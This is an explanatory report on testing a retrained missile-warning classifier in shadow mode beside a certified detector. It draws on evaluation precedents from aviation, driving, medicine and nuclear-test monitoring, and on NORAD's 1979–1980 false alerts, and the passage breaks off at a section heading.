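# Running a Retrained Missile-Warning Detector in Shadow Mode Beside the Certified System

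## What a shadow detector is and why missile warning might use one

Shadow mode tests new software on live data before anyone depends on it. The new version runs beside the system in use and receives the same inputs. Engineers record its outputs, but no operator sees them and they trigger no action.

In missile warning, the method pairs two detectors. The baseline is the certified detector whose outputs currently feed the warning process. The candidate is a retrained detector that its developers want to use instead. A disagreement occurs when the two give different outputs for the same event. Analysts would have to judge the candidate's readiness from these disagreements, using a record that will hopefully never contain a nuclear attack.

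### From a heat signal to a warning

The first sign of a ballistic missile launch is the heat of the missile's motor. U.S. Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) satellites detect that heat within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile through the middle of its flight, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*.

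A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the command responsible for nuclear forces, divides missile warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, summarizes the redacted text and cautions that newer rules may have replaced it. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion against a background of aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means using the event's location, heading and other features to decide whether it threatens US interests. Notification means passing the result to command centers. Crews also "type" the missile, or assign it to a class, because the type determines who has to act. For a strategic attack, the system is meant to provide confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, infrared and radar,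 an arrangement known as dual phenomenology.

The Missile Warning Center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, combines the data from space and ground, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Missile Warning Center Fact Sheet* (2022). The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace command, then judges whether North America is under attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how, during the Cold War, NORAD's command director checked each foreign launch with sensor sites around the world and told a conference of command posts whether the missile was a threat. If the signs of an attack grow stronger, further conferences bring in the President, who alone can order a nuclear response. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026; not Hayes) puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes. In November 1979 a training tape error at NORAD advanced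 this process as far as a threat assessment conference, but not to the missile attack conference that would have come next.

A learned classifier, meaning a program that acquires its sorting rules from labeled examples, could do part of this work at several points. It could separate rocket plumes from sunlit cloud, or assign a missile type from the way a plume brightens and moves. Further along, it could combine satellite and radar tracks into one estimate of where the missile will land. Automation as such is old here: Hays notes that the satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP) were using automated recognition of infrared signatures by the 1970s. For a worked example, put the classifier at the ground station, after the signal processing and before the crew releases a report. Let it give each infrared event one of three labels: attack on North America, other launch, or no launch. (A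 real system would use finer categories.)

Any detector in that position has a threshold, and lowering it catches fainter plumes but lets through more glare. Strategic Command accepted this trade-off in the 2011 instruction, which treats the rate of "anomalous" reports as something operators can adjust but never bring to zero. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in a theater of war, commanders chose speed and accepted more false reports because the flight times are so short, but for strategic attack they demand "unambiguous" warning. Hayes thinks that demand is unrealistic because real information usually arrives degraded.

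### Why a detector needs retraining, and then new evidence

The data that reach a warning detector change as the satellites and targets change. The Space Force retired the last two DSP satellites in September 2026 (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026), ending a data stream that began in the 1970s. The Space Development Agency is building a low-orbit constellation of at least 300 to 500 satellites. It plans to award contracts for a new batch every two years and will have to replace each batch about five years after launch, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article from the Space Force's acquisition command, describes Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons as dimmer on radar and in some cases able to maneuver.

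A detector trained on the old satellites' data would then receive inputs unlike its training examples, which statisticians call distribution shift. Its error rates can change even if its code stays the same. The usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. If each new batch of satellites prompted a retraining, someone would have to decide about every two years whether to trust a new version.

The old version's certification doesn't settle that question. An engineer who changes one line of ordinary software can often trace what the line affects and retest those parts. Retraining may adjust most of a classifier's numerical parameters at once, so there is no small changed part to retest. Even if the surrounding code is identical, the outputs can differ on events that nobody thought to check. A candidate can do better than the baseline on average and still fail on launches that the baseline handled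 well, such as those a satellite views at a shallow angle.

A retrained detector would very likely count as a change that needs fresh approval. Strategic Command certified the SBIRS and DSP sensor data for both strategic and theater warning, and configuration control boards oversee changes to the network, Hayes reports. The Missile Warning Center is responsible for change control and for overseeing operational tests, according to the U.S. Space Force. Neither document covers retrained classifiers, and Hays notes that the directives on formal certification of nuclear command systems are classified. The evidence that approvers would ask for is not public.

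### Three conditions, and four arrangements that fail them

A shadow run has to meet three conditions. The candidate receives the same live inputs as the baseline, so that any disagreement comes from the detectors and not their data. Engineers record all of the candidate's outputs, including the times when it reports nothing. Finally, the candidate has no operational authority, so none of its outputs can reach an operator or trigger a step in the warning process. Showing its labels on a spare screen on the operations floor would break the last condition, because a crew member who glanced at them might hesitate over the baseline's report.

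An example helps distinguish shadow mode from similar ways of running or testing a second detector. Suppose a submarine fires a ballistic missile on a test flight toward a range in its own country. The baseline correctly labels it as another launch, but the candidate labels it as an attack on North America.

In shadow mode, the wrong label goes into a log. The crew works from the baseline's label, so no one receives a false attack warning. Analysts later compare the log with radar tracks and other information about the test. This step, called adjudication, uses evidence from outside the two detectors to determine what the event was.

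A hot backup is a second system that runs continuously so that it can take over at once. Under the 2011 instruction, the SBIRS ground sites worked this way: two sites could operate in parallel and both could release data, but only one was "prime" at any time. If the candidate were installed at the backup site, its false label would probably do no harm as long as the prime site worked. But if the prime site failed a minute before the launch, the false label would go out. A backup therefore needs approval before it starts running, and a shadow run is supposed to supply evidence for that approval.

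A voting ensemble gives the candidate operational authority because a common rule combines its output with the baseline's. If either detector can raise the alarm, the candidate's mistake becomes a false alarm. If both must agree, the mistake does no harm this time, but the candidate could later block a correct warning from the baseline.

In an offline test, engineers save the sensor data from the launch and run the candidate on it later, perhaps after several weeks. The false label will probably appear again, and they can repeat the run as often as they like. But the test doesn't reproduce live conditions, with their late data and sensor dropouts, and it leaves out every event that nobody thought worth saving.

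Before the US Space Force accepts a new system, it uses a trial period in which a unit runs the system in its operational configuration with safeguards. The crew would have to deal with any false label the system produced. This gives a trial period one advantage over shadow mode, which cannot show how people would respond to the candidate's alarms because no one sees them.

### False alarms, misses and the empty column

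Comparing two detectors requires a table with the truth along the top. In the table below, each letter is the number of events in its cell.

| Outputs | An attack is under way | No attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Both report an attack | a: both detect it | e: both give a false alarm |
| Only the baseline reports an attack | b: the candidate misses it | f: the baseline gives a false alarm |
| Only the candidate reports an attack | c: the baseline misses it | g: the candidate gives a false alarm |
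| Neither reports an attack | d: both miss it | h: both are right |

A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none, and a miss is a failure to report a real attack. Detection probability, also called sensitivity, is the chance that a detector reports a real attack. The natural estimate of it for the candidate is (a + c) / (a + b + c + d). The candidate's false-alarm rate per event is (e + g) / (e + f + g + h), and analysts can also count false alarms per year. The candidate and the certified system disagree on the events in b, c, f and g.

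Theater warning crews already classify errors in roughly these terms. The 2011 instruction defines a false report as one that fails the release criteria or describes an event that never happened. Failing to release an event that met the criteria counts as a "mission failure", and assigning a missile to the wrong class is a separate error. These definitions cover the combined performance of the crew and its equipment, whereas a shadow run would score only the detector.

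In an invented example, a year has 10,000 events and no attack. The baseline gives three false alarms and the candidate gives two, with one event triggering both. Then e = 1, f = 2, g = 1 and h = 9,996. The false-alarm rates are 3 in 10,000 for the baseline and 2 in 10,000 for the candidate, and three disagreements need adjudication. Because there were no attacks, the estimate of the candidate's detection probability is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

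The central difficulty is that peacetime provides many missile launches but no nuclear attacks on North America. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, and notes that hundreds may fly in a day during a war such as the one in Ukraine. These test flights, space launches and strikes in distant wars all belong in the right-hand column, so the left-hand column stays empty however long the run lasts. A candidate might raise fewer false alarms only because it has a higher threshold, which would also suppress a true warning, and evaluators can't distinguish that from a real improvement using the right-hand column alone.

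### What is public about machine learning in missile warning

There are few public statements on the subject, and the firmest comes from a company. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted new data-processing software at the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley. The software is part of FORGE, the ground system replacing the older one for handling missile-warning data. Its developer, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and credited it, along with better image processing and signal detection, with a large gain in sensitivity. Official accounts of the same delivery from Space Systems Command, which buys the system, and Space Operations Command, whose crews use it, describe faster and more accurate processing but do not mention AI or machine learning. The difference may only be one of emphasis. A contractor has commercial reasons to advertise AI, and SciTec's phrase could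 cover anything from a small noise filter to a classifier that identifies missile types.

FORGE is also due to support the strategic mission. Sodders wrote that by early 2027 it would support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which keeps the round-the-clock watch.

Elsewhere the military is openly looking for such tools. The Space Force runs a laboratory for infrared warning data whose staff want a "virtual operator" to sort out low-priority events, according to Payload's *Space Force Turns to TAP Labs to Bridge Tech Gaps*. The laboratory gives companies unclassified synthetic data so they can develop algorithms without seeing secret satellite reports. A classifier trained that way would first run on real data later, which is a good argument for a shadow run. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked for AI that fuses sensor data on space and missile threats and issues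 alerts with confidence scores. Bidders were to show gains in speed and accuracy over "existing baseline systems", as Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. The request covers missile defense and space threats broadly, so it is weak evidence about nuclear warning.

Policy statements focus on the human decision. In a 2025 statement to Congress that Hays quotes, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said a human would take part in every action "critical to informing and executing" a President's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" plausibly includes warning. Cotton's successor has also said that AI will not replace humans for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. Hays finds no explicit US policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of nuclear command. None of this rules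 out a learned classifier further down the chain, with a crew checking its reports.

None of these accounts describes a learned classifier running in shadow mode beside a certified nuclear-warning detector. The closest case is the trial period before the Space Force accepted the first part of FORGE, the framework, in April 2024. The unit tested the framework against real-world events alongside legacy systems, SpaceWar reports, and the trial gave the unit a chance to stress the framework significantly, according to SatNews' *SSC achieves operational acceptance of OPIR Battlespace Awareness Center (OBAC) on FORGE* (2024). But the framework is the computing platform that the processing software runs on, and neither account suggests that a retrained detector was on trial. Much of this field is secret, so a shadow run could have taken place without any public trace, but on the public evidence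 the case is hypothetical.

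## What shadow runs have shown in aviation, driving, medicine and nuclear-test monitoring

Published results from shadow runs and similar tests in other fields give some idea of what a missile-warning run could achieve. How far each result transfers depends mostly on how often the event that matters appears in the data and how soon anyone finds out what really happened.

### Air traffic control

European air traffic researchers call the method passive shadow mode. *Single Remote Tower Validation Strategy*, a planning document from the European research program SESAR, describes such trials of a remote tower, where a controller watches a distant airport on screens fed by live cameras instead of through a window. In these trials, the remote tower is "non-interfering" and plays no active part in managing traffic.

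The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the program, describes a three-week trial in Malmö, Sweden. Twelve controllers followed live air and ground traffic at Ängelholm airport, 100 km away, in daylight, at dawn, in darkness, and in clear and poor visibility. The early feedback was that the picture was "now pretty impressive", although the Dutch aviation regulator, which took part, listed some areas for improvement. SESAR published this account before it had finished evaluating the results. The account is decent evidence that the picture was usable, but weak evidence of how often a controller would miss something.

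*Which data provide the best insight?* (Friedrich and Möhlenbrink, 2013) describes a German trial that more directly compared how controllers at Erfurt-Weimar airport observed traffic from the real tower and from a remote workplace with a live video panorama. The real tower provided a reference for what a controller should be able to see.

A controller in a passive trial can't clear an aircraft to land, so the trial can show whether the controller spots a vehicle on the runway but not whether they could keep aircraft apart through a busy hour. The German exercise was also meant for airports with little traffic, where dangerous situations are presumably rare.

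Remote towers went into service, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the first approved use in the world was a center serving Örnsköldsvik airport in Sweden. Serving several airports from one place required separate trials. In November 2014 the Norwegian operator Avinor ran a shadow trial in Bodø that covered two airfields in the Lofoten Islands.

In these trials, unlike in the missile-warning design described earlier, people watched the candidate's output. This was safe because they sat in a different building from the controllers in charge. A warning organization could copy this by seating a second crew in a closed room with no line to the operations floor. That would give some evidence of how crews handle the candidate's alarms, though a crew may behave differently when it knows that nothing depends on its decision.

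Tools that predict conflicts are harder to test this way. ERATO, a French tool, warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *ERATO* reports that live trials in France and real-time simulations in Italy showed significant benefits for safety and capacity, and the control center at Brest went on to use the tool for at least two years. The ministry gives no error rates with that claim, and they would have been hard to measure in a passive run. The tool might predict a conflict ten minutes ahead, and the controller, who can't see the prediction, might notice the same danger and turn one of the aircraft. The two would then pass safely, and nobody would learn whether the prediction was right.

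### The ERAM acceptance test

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to get around this difficulty when it tested En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM). ERAM was to replace both the Host computers that processed flight data for high-altitude traffic and the conflict-prediction tool that ran with them. Vivona, Paglione and colleagues analyze the formal acceptance test of September 2007 in *Definition and Demonstration of a Methodology for Validating Aircraft Trajectory Predictors*. The FAA based the requirements on the rule that ERAM had to perform at least as well as the old system. ERAM met two of the eight requirements, both concerning how much warning it gave of a conflict, and failed the other six.

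| What the FAA measured | Limit | ERAM in September 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude errors in level flight | 0.0016 | 0.0088 |
| Altitude errors in climbs and descents | 0.1431 | 0.1785 |
| Missed conflicts between aircraft | 0.025 | 0.067 |
| Missed conflicts with special-use airspace | 0.02 | 0.062 |
| False alerts between aircraft | four separate limits | exceeded three |
| False alerts for special-use airspace | five separate limits | exceeded two |

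The test used recorded traffic, so it was not a shadow run. To check the altitude requirements, the FAA fed ERAM data saved from the Host computers and radars, then compared its predictions with the altitudes the aircraft had flown. For level flight, the share of flight segments with an unacceptably large error was more than five times the limit.

Recorded traffic contains hardly any conflicts because controllers had kept the aircraft apart, so the FAA changed the times in the recordings. For example, if two aircraft had crossed the same point five minutes apart, moving every message about one of them by five minutes would bring them together. The altered recordings kept the radar glitches and message delays of real operations, but Vivona and colleagues class this part of the test as simulation because the conflicts were artificial.

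ERAM missed 6.7% of the artificial conflicts between aircraft, against a limit of 2.5%. This miss rate is the closest aviation equivalent to a warning detector's chance of missing an attack. A passive run on live traffic could probably have found ERAM's altitude errors, but it probably couldn't have measured the miss rate. Even the false-alert rate can't be measured in live traffic, because checking whether a predicted conflict is false means letting the aircraft fly on, which no controller would do.

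ERAM passed all eight requirements in November 2008, after more than a year of repairs. Vivona and colleagues think a more systematic order of tests would probably have found the faults sooner and at less cost. That claim deserves some caution because they are promoting their own method and had the benefit of hindsight. It is easier to accept their view that live testing is the most realistic but covers only the conditions that occur on the day, and that waiting for every extreme case would take too long and cost too much. Vivona and colleagues also advise engineers to store the inputs from an expensive test so they can run a repaired version on the same data. In most cases, the results are equivalent to repeating the test.

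### Automated driving

In driving, shadow runs usually compare the car's software with a human driver. The software receives the live camera images and works out how it would steer and brake, while the human controls the car. Engineers then look for moments when the two differ, such as when the driver brakes hard but the software would have kept going.

Tesla has made the best-known claims for this method. In October 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told reporters that new cars would run the company's driving software in shadow mode. The logs would show where the software would have prevented an accident and where it would have caused one, and Musk expected to show regulators these statistics.

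Tesla later described a more modest use of shadow mode. At an investor event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, described a neural network that predicts when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Tesla ran it silently in customers' cars, collected the cases it got wrong, and retrained it on them. In a 2021 conference talk, Karpathy said that Tesla had gone through seven such rounds while building a camera-only system. Engineers had written 221 triggers, which are rules for choosing the clips a car sends back.

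These were company talks about the company's own product, without data that outsiders could check, but they make a believable case that shadow runs are good at finding training examples. A prediction about cutting in is easy to score, because within a few seconds the other car either moves over or stays in its lane. But a log of triggered clips is a poor basis for an error rate. To calculate one, engineers also need a count of all the uneventful driving in which the software was right, and of the errors that no trigger caught.

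Musk's original claim, about accidents, is much harder to support. Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second, and the software would have braked at 4 meters per second squared while the human driver kept a steady speed. After two seconds, the software's car would be moving at 12 meters per second and would be 8 meters behind the real one, so the cameras would no longer show the road from its position. The driver behind might have braked too, or might have hit the car. The recording can't show which, because the real car didn't brake.

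Researchers call this kind of scoring open-loop evaluation, because the software's choices don't affect its later inputs. In closed-loop evaluation they do, in a simulator or on the road. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested driving networks both ways in a simulator and found that two models with identical prediction errors on recorded data could differ dramatically in how well they drove. A small steering error that repeats can carry a car out of its lane, while a larger one that soon reverses may do no harm.

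Ordinary driving can also make a weak planner look good. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, studied nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. In about three quarters of it, the car goes straight. A planner that received only the car's own motion, with no camera images, came close to the best published systems on the usual open-loop scores. Such a planner would drive into a stopped truck, but it scores well because continuing as before is correct for most of the recorded driving.

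Missile warning carries a similar risk. In peacetime, a candidate that never reports an attack would still agree with a well-behaved baseline on almost every event.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that tries to fill in some of the missing consequences. It supplements real recordings with artificial camera views from positions near the recorded path, to test whether a planner can recover after drifting from what the human driver did. The method's scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop simulator scores, against 70% for the best earlier open-loop method. This is a useful gain, but the comparison was with a simulator, not with accidents on the road.

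Some authors use "shadow driving" for supervised tests in which the software steers and a human stands ready to take over. Those tests show the consequences of the software's choices because the software has control. They are closer to a trial period than to shadow mode, so their results shouldn't count as evidence for what a silent run can find.

Missile warning largely avoids the problem of unobserved consequences. A detector labels a missile already in flight, and the label doesn't change where the missile goes, so analysts can compare both detectors' labels with the same flight, much as Tesla could check a predicted cut-in. The exception is evidence collected only because the baseline raised an alarm. If a baseline report prompts a closer look by another sensor, analysts will know more about the events the baseline detected than about those only the candidate detected.

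### Medicine

Hospitals call a shadow run a silent trial. The truth comes from later tests or from the course of the illness.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a silent trial of a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that sometimes comes from a blockage. The model was supposed to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys had a blockage. Its developers, at a children's hospital in Toronto, scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A perfect model scores 1. This model had scored 0.90 in earlier testing, but in the silent trial it scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

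The developers traced the drop to differences between the old and new data in patients' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys with a blockage, and the image format. After they dealt with these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. If the hospital had relied on the earlier result, clinicians would have been using a useless model.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Otles and colleagues (2021) report a much smaller drop and try more carefully to explain it. Their model estimates the risk that a patient at the University of Michigan's hospital will catch an infection during their stay. They ran it on incoming data from 26,864 hospital stays between July 2020 and June 2021, and compared the result with a test on saved records from the year before. The AUC fell from 0.778 to 0.767, well within the margin of error.

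The Brier score got clearly worse, rising from 0.163 to 0.189. This score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the patient became infected and 0 if not, so lower is better. The model ranked patients about as well as before, but its predicted risks were further from the outcomes. This is a practical problem for a detector with a fixed threshold, because a general shift in its scores changes how many alarms it raises even if the ranking stays the same.

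Otles and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the data system rather than to changes in patients or treatment, even though that year included the COVID-19 pandemic. The live feed and the research database supplied and processed the same kinds of information slightly differently, so the model's inputs differed from those in its retrospective test.

These two trials are the best argument here for running a missile-warning candidate on live data. A ground station could easily face the same faults, a new image format or a live feed that differs from the archive, especially after a change of satellites. Ordinary launches pass through the same feed, so such faults can show up without an attack, but some would still go unnoticed. The Toronto team could tell that its model had fallen to the level of guessing because the trial included infants both with and without a blockage. If the data had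 contained only healthy kidneys, a model that could no longer recognize a blockage might have looked fine.

A silent trial can't measure whether a model helps patients, because no one acts on the model's output. It can also understate the accuracy of a model that predicts a decline in a patient's condition. If a nurse notices the same signs and treats the patient in time, the decline never happens and the correct prediction is counted as a false alarm. The same problem arises in aviation when a model correctly predicts that two aircraft will come too close and a controller separates them first.

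### Nuclear-test monitoring

The closest precedent is at the CTBTO, the organization preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It watches for a rare and grave event, a nuclear test, using data that arrive around the clock from a worldwide network of sensors. It has spent years comparing a machine-learning program with the software already in use.

The International Data Centre in Vienna processes signals from the network's stations. When the ground shakes at a station, software records a detection. Another program, Global Association, then groups detections at different stations that appear to come from the same earthquake or explosion, and produces an automatic list of events. Analysts review the list by hand, correcting some events, rejecting others and adding those the software missed. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification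 with Informative Missingness* (2026) explains one reason for the rejections. The automatic step considers only the stations that detected something, but an analyst who sees that other stations recorded nothing often concludes that the event is false.

NET-VISA is the intended successor. It uses Bayesian inference, which weighs each possible set of events by how likely such events are in general and how well they explain the signals:

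P(events | signals) ∝ P(signals | events) × P(events)

A large earthquake is a poor explanation for the signals if a nearby, working station did not record it, so the program can use the lack of a recording as evidence, roughly as an analyst does.

The developers compared the two programs against the analysts' reviewed bulletin. Le Bras, Kushida and colleagues (2017), in *NET-VISA, a Bayesian method next-generation automatic association software*, reported that in preliminary tests automatic events matched analyst-reviewed events at a 10% higher rate with NET-VISA than with the existing program. *NET-VISA from Cradle to Adulthood* describes extensive offline tests in which NET-VISA missed significantly fewer events. It also found some events that the analysts had missed.

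That last result favors NET-VISA but complicates the comparison. If analysts overlook a real event that NET-VISA finds, a simple match against their bulletin counts it as a false alarm. The bulletin is also biased toward the existing software because analysts start from that software's list, as Bondár, Arora and Le Bras pointed out in *NET-VISA*, a conference presentation. They turned to an earthquake catalog from the US National Earthquake Information Center, which doesn't depend on either program. Worldwide, that catalog starts at a higher magnitude, so it can't settle disputes about the weakest events, which could include a small or muffled nuclear test.

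Missile-warning analysts would face the same choice. If they start with the events the baseline reported, their comparison will tend to favor the baseline. An outside source avoids this bias but may cover only large, obvious launches.

NET-VISA first produced its own list in parallel with the official one. Since January 2018 the Data Centre has also used it as a "scanner". Analysts still start with the existing program's list, then look at additional events that NET-VISA proposes. This goes beyond shadow mode because analysts see NET-VISA's output while doing their work. However, NET-VISA can't remove events, and an analyst decides whether to accept each one it proposes.

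Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, compared bulletins from three periods. The analysts' bulletin listed about 4.6% more events after the scanner came into use, or about seven more a day, which implies a total of roughly 150 a day. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with the software, because earthquakes don't arrive at a steady rate. Still, analysts accepted these events one by one, so this is better evidence than a raw count of the candidate's own detections.

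The parallel lists also showed that the two programs follow different rules. NET-VISA formed some events that didn't meet the organization's criteria for an event, such as how much station evidence is required. Applying those criteria to its output reduced its measured performance by 5%, so part of its apparent advantage came from looser rules. Two missile-warning detectors could differ in the same way, for instance if the candidate requires fewer sensor readings than the baseline to report a launch.

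Much of this evidence comes from people who helped to develop NET-VISA, including Le Bras and Arora. The CTBTO has been cautious about switching to it. The idea dates from 2009, and *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023) describes the software as still in development. The caution makes sense because the automatic lists are the first of the Data Centre's products that would show a suspicious explosion.

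The organization has also tested its reference, the analysts' reviewed bulletin, by comparing it with a separate reference bulletin in September 2024 as part of a wider acceptance test. Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues explain in *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline* that the organization set the metrics and requirements beforehand, which protects against choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results. A missile-warning organization could test its own adjudicators in the same way.

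Nearly all the events in these comparisons were earthquakes. North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017, far too few tests to give a detection rate. Earthquakes can reasonably stand in for explosions when testing how well a program groups signals, because waves from an explosion travel through the same rock to the same stations. A program that is better at grouping signals from small earthquakes is probably also better at grouping those from a small explosion. The count of matched events doesn't measure whether anyone would then recognize that event as an explosion.

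### How often the event occurs and how soon the truth arrives

The table sets these cases beside missile warning.

| Task | Event that matters | How often it appears in the data | When the truth arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting aircraft conflicts | Two aircraft pass too close | Hardly ever, because controllers prevent it | Within minutes, unless a controller steps in |
| Predicting that a car will cut in | The car changes lanes | Constantly, across a large fleet | Within seconds |
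| Planning a car's whole path | A crash | Rarely | Never, for a path the car didn't take |
| Predicting infection in hospital | A patient becomes infected | Regularly, over a year of admissions | During the hospital stay |
| Grouping seismic signals | A nuclear test | A handful of times in decades, among about 150 other events a day | After the analysts' review |
| Warning of nuclear attack | An attack on North America | Never, in peacetime | Usually within the hour |

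Missile warning does well in the last column because an intercontinental missile lands within about half an hour, so everyone soon knows when a reported attack was false. Finer details, such as the type of missile, can take longer to establish. A shadow run should therefore be able to produce evidence on false alarms about as good as Tesla's on cut-ins and better than anything the FAA could get from live traffic. How much that evidence proves depends on how long the run lasts.

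The precedents stop being useful at the frequency column, because none of these programs obtained a miss rate from live data in which the event never occurred. Hospitals could measure how often their models missed a case because patients kept falling ill. The CTBTO relied on earthquakes, which resemble nuclear tests in some respects, and the FAA constructed aircraft conflicts from recorded flights.

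## Setting up the shadow channel so that it cannot affect warnings

A shadow run must send live data to the candidate without letting anything pass back to the certified system, and this is hard to guarantee. Between November 1979 and June 1980, tests and test messages repeatedly caused live US warning displays to show missiles that did not exist. A shadow channel could fail in the same ways, although those incidents did not involve machine learning.

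### Simulated attacks on live displays

On November 9, 1979, simulated attack data entered the missile-warning part of 427M, the group of computers NORAD used to process warnings, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The false warning then went out automatically to other command centers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), drawing on declassified documents, reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command forces in a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

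In a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter how officers recognized the error. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and the command center at the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors. Within about a minute, officers there and at NORAD noticed inconsistencies. For example, NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. By Brown's account, officials rejected the warning in less than six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, a short historical note, gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from the first appearance of the test data rather than from the first alarm.

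How the data crossed into the live system is still unclear. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls that a distortion, because the simulation was software already in use for testing the 427M computers. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, blames a human error that connected the test computer to the live system. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, writes that testers meant to use an off-line backup and ran the scenario on the operational system instead. (Smith's article also has US nuclear forces preparing to respond, which Brown's memorandum contradicts.)

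The best evidence is probably a letter from NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reporting the results of a four-month investigation. Tests could not reproduce the failure of the device involved, a Message Generator Recorder, and Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. So there is good evidence that simulated data entered the live warning computers, but it doesn't show which connection or switch let them in.

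Brown assured Carter that a repeat was impossible because of a ban on connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. Within four months, test data twice reached NORAD as real data by other routes, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On March 5, engineers were running simulations on a new radar that was not yet operational. Its computer misidentified a simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and transmitted test data as real.

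Neither error led to a military reaction. For the March 6 test, organizers had notified all participants 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open, so everyone understood the problem at once. These precautions limited the harm but did not prevent the leak. The radar incident is the closest known precedent for a leaking shadow channel, because a system with no authority to warn anyone sent a false target into the live network. That system evidently had a working link to NORAD, with only software separating simulated targets from real ones.

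### A test message in the form of a warning

The false alerts of June 1980 began in a routine test of the communication lines. Hart and Goldwater investigated them for the Senate Armed Services Committee, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how sensor data reached the command posts. The warning satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate center in Maryland. All other sensors reported only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three posts.

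NORAD checked those lines by constantly transmitting a filler message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros in place of the missile counts. When a chip failed in the multiplexer that assembled these messages, the device began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The sensors and the main computer worked correctly throughout, according to a Pentagon statement in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems* (1981).

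In the early hours of June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles too. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted about half an hour, although officers at every post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers were convinced because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

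In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that NORAD's own screen never showed the false data because it received its information by another route. The separate route was useful as a cross-check, but it also kept NORAD from seeing what it was sending to everyone else.

On June 6, NORAD caused a second alert while searching for the fault. It put its computers back in their June 3 configuration to try to reproduce the error, while they were still feeding the other command posts. The false missile warnings returned, and SAC crews started their engines again. Engineers had added a software trap after June 3 to catch such an error, but it did not work in time. GAO lists this event as a threat assessment conference, the middle of the three alert levels. The Senate report does not, and Brown mentioned only the lowest level, so GAO is probably wrong.

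NORAD then changed the line-check message to a format with no field for a missile count. It also added a display of everything it was transmitting, and software that checked outgoing messages against the data behind them.

A separate test facility was the remedy for the November 1979 incident. NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before then but did not get one for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive. The new facility cost $16 million and worked like the 427M system, but it stood outside the mountain and had no electrical connection to it. Developers could load simulated attacks and overload the software without touching the live computers. GAO expected this to prevent a repeat of the November 1979 incident, but it could not have prevented the failure of June 3, which began in operational equipment.

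NORAD also created a unit in 1980 to keep test data out of live warning. Smith reports that it oversees about 150 test and exercise set-ups a year and has never had an incident. This is only modest evidence that the arrangement works, because it is an official account of the unit's own record.

A shadow run can use separate computers of this kind, but they can't be fully isolated because the candidate needs live data, which requires at least one line between the two sides.

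### Where to split the data

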